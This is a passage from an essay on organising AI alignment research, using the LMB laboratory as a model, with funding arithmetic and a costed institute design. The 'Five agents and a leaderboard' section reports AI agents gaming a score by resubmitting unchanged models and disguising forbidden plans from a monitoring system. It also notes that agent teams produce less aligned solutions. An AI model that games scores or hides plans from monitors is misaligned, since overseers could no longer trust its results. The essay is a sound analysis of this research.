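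A funder can choose between projects without settling on one forecast of when advanced AI will arrive. Suppose that a project needs ten years, that its result will be useless once advanced AI arrives, and that the funder sees a 40 per cent chance of having that long. The project is a better choice than a two-year project that is just as likely to work and certain to finish in time only if its result would be worth at least 2.5 times as much (1 ÷ 0.4). If the chance of having ten years is 10 per cent, its result must be worth ten times as much. Brenner's worm project might have been worth 2.5 times as much as a two-year alternative, but few projects would be worth ten times as much.

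The calculation changes if AI speeds up the research, or if governments and companies slow AI down. Irving thinks the right time to slow down has already passed and that the useful answer is "now".

Long pooled funding also lets people drop a failed idea without losing their jobs, which is useful even if AI timelines are short. Alignment funders could offer this security but seldom do so for long. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving, but for only two years. FAR.AI offers long-term posts, but it also aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Perutz could not honestly have promised even one when his unit began in 1947.

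Permanent posts are harder to justify. A job for life is worth less to someone who expects the world to change completely within three years, and it would commit an institute to people whose skills may soon be out of date. Ramakrishnan saw the LMB's security as insurance in case his work on the ribosome took ten years. Promising a year or two of pay after a project ends would provide much of the same insurance for less money.

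Freedom from teaching is already normal outside universities, so there is little to copy. But the LMB trains students and postdocs, and most of them take its methods with them when they leave. An alignment institute that hired only experienced people would lose this way of spreading its methods.

### Instruments that belong to someone else

Perutz chose haemoglobin partly because it was easy to get, but the most capable AI models belong to companies that decide who may study them and how closely. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do research that requires such models and a lot of compute.

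Even an outsider who can use a model may not know how the company trained it. Irving hopes Resolution can show AI companies which kinds of training methods work and which fail, but he admits that many parts of their systems may be "invisible to us".

The companies also decide what to publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. People at the LMB heard about their neighbours' failures at lunch, but someone who has to rely on a company's published papers may miss results that would have changed their mind.

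How much this matters depends on the problem. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a forum post, says small safety groups mostly have the resources to study only models about the size of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Anyone can now download models with nearly fifty times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These are good enough for many experiments, but not for finding out what an unreleased model does.

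The LMB had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the best X-ray sources became too large for one institute to build, so its scientists used synchrotrons run by other institutions. AI companies could similarly offer outside researchers scheduled time on unreleased models. Unlike the synchrotrons' owners, however, an AI company has a stake in what visitors find. Resolution's founders also expect companies to keep their strongest models private for long periods.

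Compute and research engineers are the nearest equivalents of the 1962 workshops. Anyone with money can rent the same processors, so compute would give an institute less of an advantage than Broad's tube did. An institute would gain more from engineers who build things nobody sells, including secure facilities, software for looking inside models, and tests that a model cannot pass by a trick.

### Five agents and a leaderboard

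*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, did alignment research. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked.

The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules. For each one, they had to improve a small, freely available model on three to five public tests.

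Four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and a separate program scored the model.

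The score for each test was the share of the gap to perfection that the training had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.4 to 0.7 had closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on the third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60 per cent. They also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

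The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The methods also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each and supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea improved results on every test without harming the model's general abilities. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a person's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

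Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven. The human researchers never saw a result and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of it was probably luck. Anthropic's summary makes the agents' advantage look even larger. It reports that they closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and the people 20 per cent, but the second figure is an average for six people. The same summary puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20 per cent.

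An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the processors, which is less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours.

A monitoring system found that the agents had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, and in the others it disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became the method that Chen and colleagues reported, but they warn that their agents were not trying very hard to escape detection.

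In the last test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. This closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The 65 per cent may be too high, because it comes from the same kind of audit that the agent was trying to improve. Outsiders could repeat most of the study using the code Anthropic has published, but this test needed an unreleased model.

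A group of six scientists may be obsolete for problems that come with a score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had already reported that agents outperformed people at training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, a task that also has a score. But Chen and colleagues say that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. Anthropic's blog carries their study under the title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which drops the important qualifier "well-characterized".

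People still have to notice new kinds of misbehaviour and build tests for them. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one test to improve, the results did not carry over to other tests, so the quality of the tests mattered a great deal. This work needs people who know one problem very well, and LMB groups were meant to provide that expertise.

The leader's job would change, however. When experiments take little effort to run, people spend their time working out which results to believe. Reading each of the 1,601 write-ups for twenty minutes would take one person about thirteen 40-hour weeks. An institute might therefore do better with more leaders, each working with a few colleagues and many agents, than with a large junior staff.

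The study gives less support to the idea that independent groups are valuable because they try different things. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used one published technique, and their scores kept rising although their ideas became no more varied. Variety may be wasteful when everyone agrees on how to score the work. It is useful as protection against a score that turns out to measure the wrong thing, but the experiment could not test that.

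### Berkeley already has places for lunch

The LMB's canteen helped because a chemist, a geneticist and a crystallographer each knew things the others needed. Alignment researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area already live and work near one another, so another place to meet would probably add little. They have less contact with people outside the field, such as the language researchers who complain that newcomers reinvent their methods.

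Resolution's plan to mix fields looks more promising than its plan to mix people who already know each other. For example, learning theory might show when to intervene in a model's training but not what behaviour to aim for, which research on oversight might supply. The two fields are related but distinct, and the scientists at the Harvard event learned most from one another when their fields were about that far apart.

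Chen and colleagues also tested something like the LMB's canteen for AI agents, a forum where five agents posted their results. When they ran the sycophancy experiment without the forum, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. Removing the survey of published research reduced the share from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. They ran each condition only once, so chance could explain both differences. Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so an institute that let its agents share everything would have to monitor how they used what they shared.

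### The case for one institute

Resolution's founders make the fullest case for bringing alignment research together, with their portfolio of approaches that can fill one another's gaps.

Pursuing several independent approaches makes it more likely that at least one will work. As a rough calculation, if twelve approaches each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. This assumes that they fail for different reasons. If there is an even chance that all twelve rest on the same mistaken assumption, the figure falls to 36 per cent. An institute therefore needs to protect real disagreement among its groups, which is difficult when they share a building, a funder and a circle of friends.

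Other writers want a permanent home for different reasons. IFP, an American think tank, argues that project grants do not give exploratory research the long-term support it needs, and that government research centres often turn into collections of separate projects. *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* calls for a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024, because no other place still did such broad research on humanity's future. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes hundreds or thousands of staff in small specialised teams, with computing resources to match those of the top companies.

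The last proposal copies the LMB's small groups but not its size. An institute of a thousand people could not hold anything like Crick Week.

### The case for a deadline

Adam Marblestone, who promotes focused research organisations (independent teams built to reach one goal in a limited time), made the opposite case on the Clearer Thinking podcast. His example was a brain-mapping system that had become too complex to split into separate papers or doctoral theses and needed an engineering team. He accepted a comparison with a small Manhattan Project but conceded that not all science would do well that way.

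Alignment research has jobs of this kind, such as building a secure facility for testing unreleased models or a set of tests that covers the worst known failures. A team could finish either one and disband. Sulston's genome sequencing outgrew the LMB in much the same way.

A stronger argument against an LMB-like institute is that its benefits might come too late. In Catalini's Paris study, laboratories took two years or more to start working with new neighbours. If Irving's forecast is right, an institute that opened next year would start to benefit from its shared building at about the time superintelligence arrived. A focused project could at least deliver something before then.

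Exceptional researchers are scarce too. Six of the LMB's nine prizes trace back to Sanger, Klug or Brenner, and no way of organising an institute can guarantee it three people like them. If an alignment institute recruits experienced researchers from smaller organisations, the field may gain little and might lose some of the variety that made the twelve approaches worth having.

Much of this disagreement is about forecasts of how much time is left. The case for an institute is strong if there are twenty years and weak if there are three. Someone unsure which forecast is right could reasonably fund focused projects for work with a clear end and, for the rest, one institute that can be closed early.

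### Twelve groups and $300 million

Nobody has proposed the institute below. The running cost of the agents comes from Chen and colleagues, and the other prices are assumptions.

It has twelve groups, each with a leader and four researchers, which makes 60 people. Twenty research engineers work for everyone, and ten others look after security, hiring and money. That is one support worker for every two researchers, compared with about one for every three scientists in the LMB's present building. The director leads one of the groups and shares decisions about money with three other group leaders.

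| Item | Assumption | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 60 at $400,000 a year, including overheads | $120 million |
| Research engineers | 20 at $400,000 a year | $40 million |
| Other staff | 10 at $200,000 a year | $10 million |
| AI agents | 300 running all the time at $4 an hour | $53 million |
| Processors | 300 at $3 an hour | $39 million |
| Pay for people whose group closes | One year each for four groups | $8 million |
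| Unallocated | For ideas nobody has had yet | $30 million |
| Total | | $300 million |

This comes to $60 million a year, between 3 and 4 per cent of what the six funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected to give in 2026. Each group costs $5 million a year, about six times as much as an LMB group at $1.30 to the pound. The budget depends heavily on how many agents each researcher uses. With twenty instead of five, agents and processors would cost about $368 million, more than everything else together.

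The groups share the compute by a fixed rule. Each group gets enough for 15 agents, which makes 180 agents in all. Compute for another 90 goes to joint requests from two or more groups, following the LMB's practice with major equipment. Compute for the last 30 is for requests that only one group believes in, because Broad's tube began with the support of only one group.

An external panel visits after 30 months, and at least half its members come from outside the alignment community. If the panel approves, the funder promises another five years of funding from that date. If not, the institute has its remaining 30 months to finish its work or find other money. The panel can also close single groups, in which case their members keep their pay for a year. It judges empirical groups by whether other people can repeat their results, and conceptual groups by whether they have turned any of their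 claims into something testable.

The institute should write down in advance what would count as failure, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. At the first review, any of these would be a bad sign:

- Outsiders repeat ten experiments chosen at random, and fewer than seven give the same result.
- Fewer than six of the twelve groups use a tool or finding from another group, so the shared building is doing little.
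- Eight or more groups are working on versions of the same idea.
- No AI company has tried any of the institute's methods on its own models.
- Four or more group leaders have left for the companies.

These signs would show that the institute was doing badly, but not whether the same people would have done better elsewhere. A funder could test this by shortlisting 24 group leaders, picking twelve by lottery to join the institute and giving the other twelve the same money where they already work. The test would detect only a large effect. If six groups in the institute and three outside it produced something important, chance alone would create a gap at least that wide about 40 per cent of the time. The comparison would also double the cost to $600 million.
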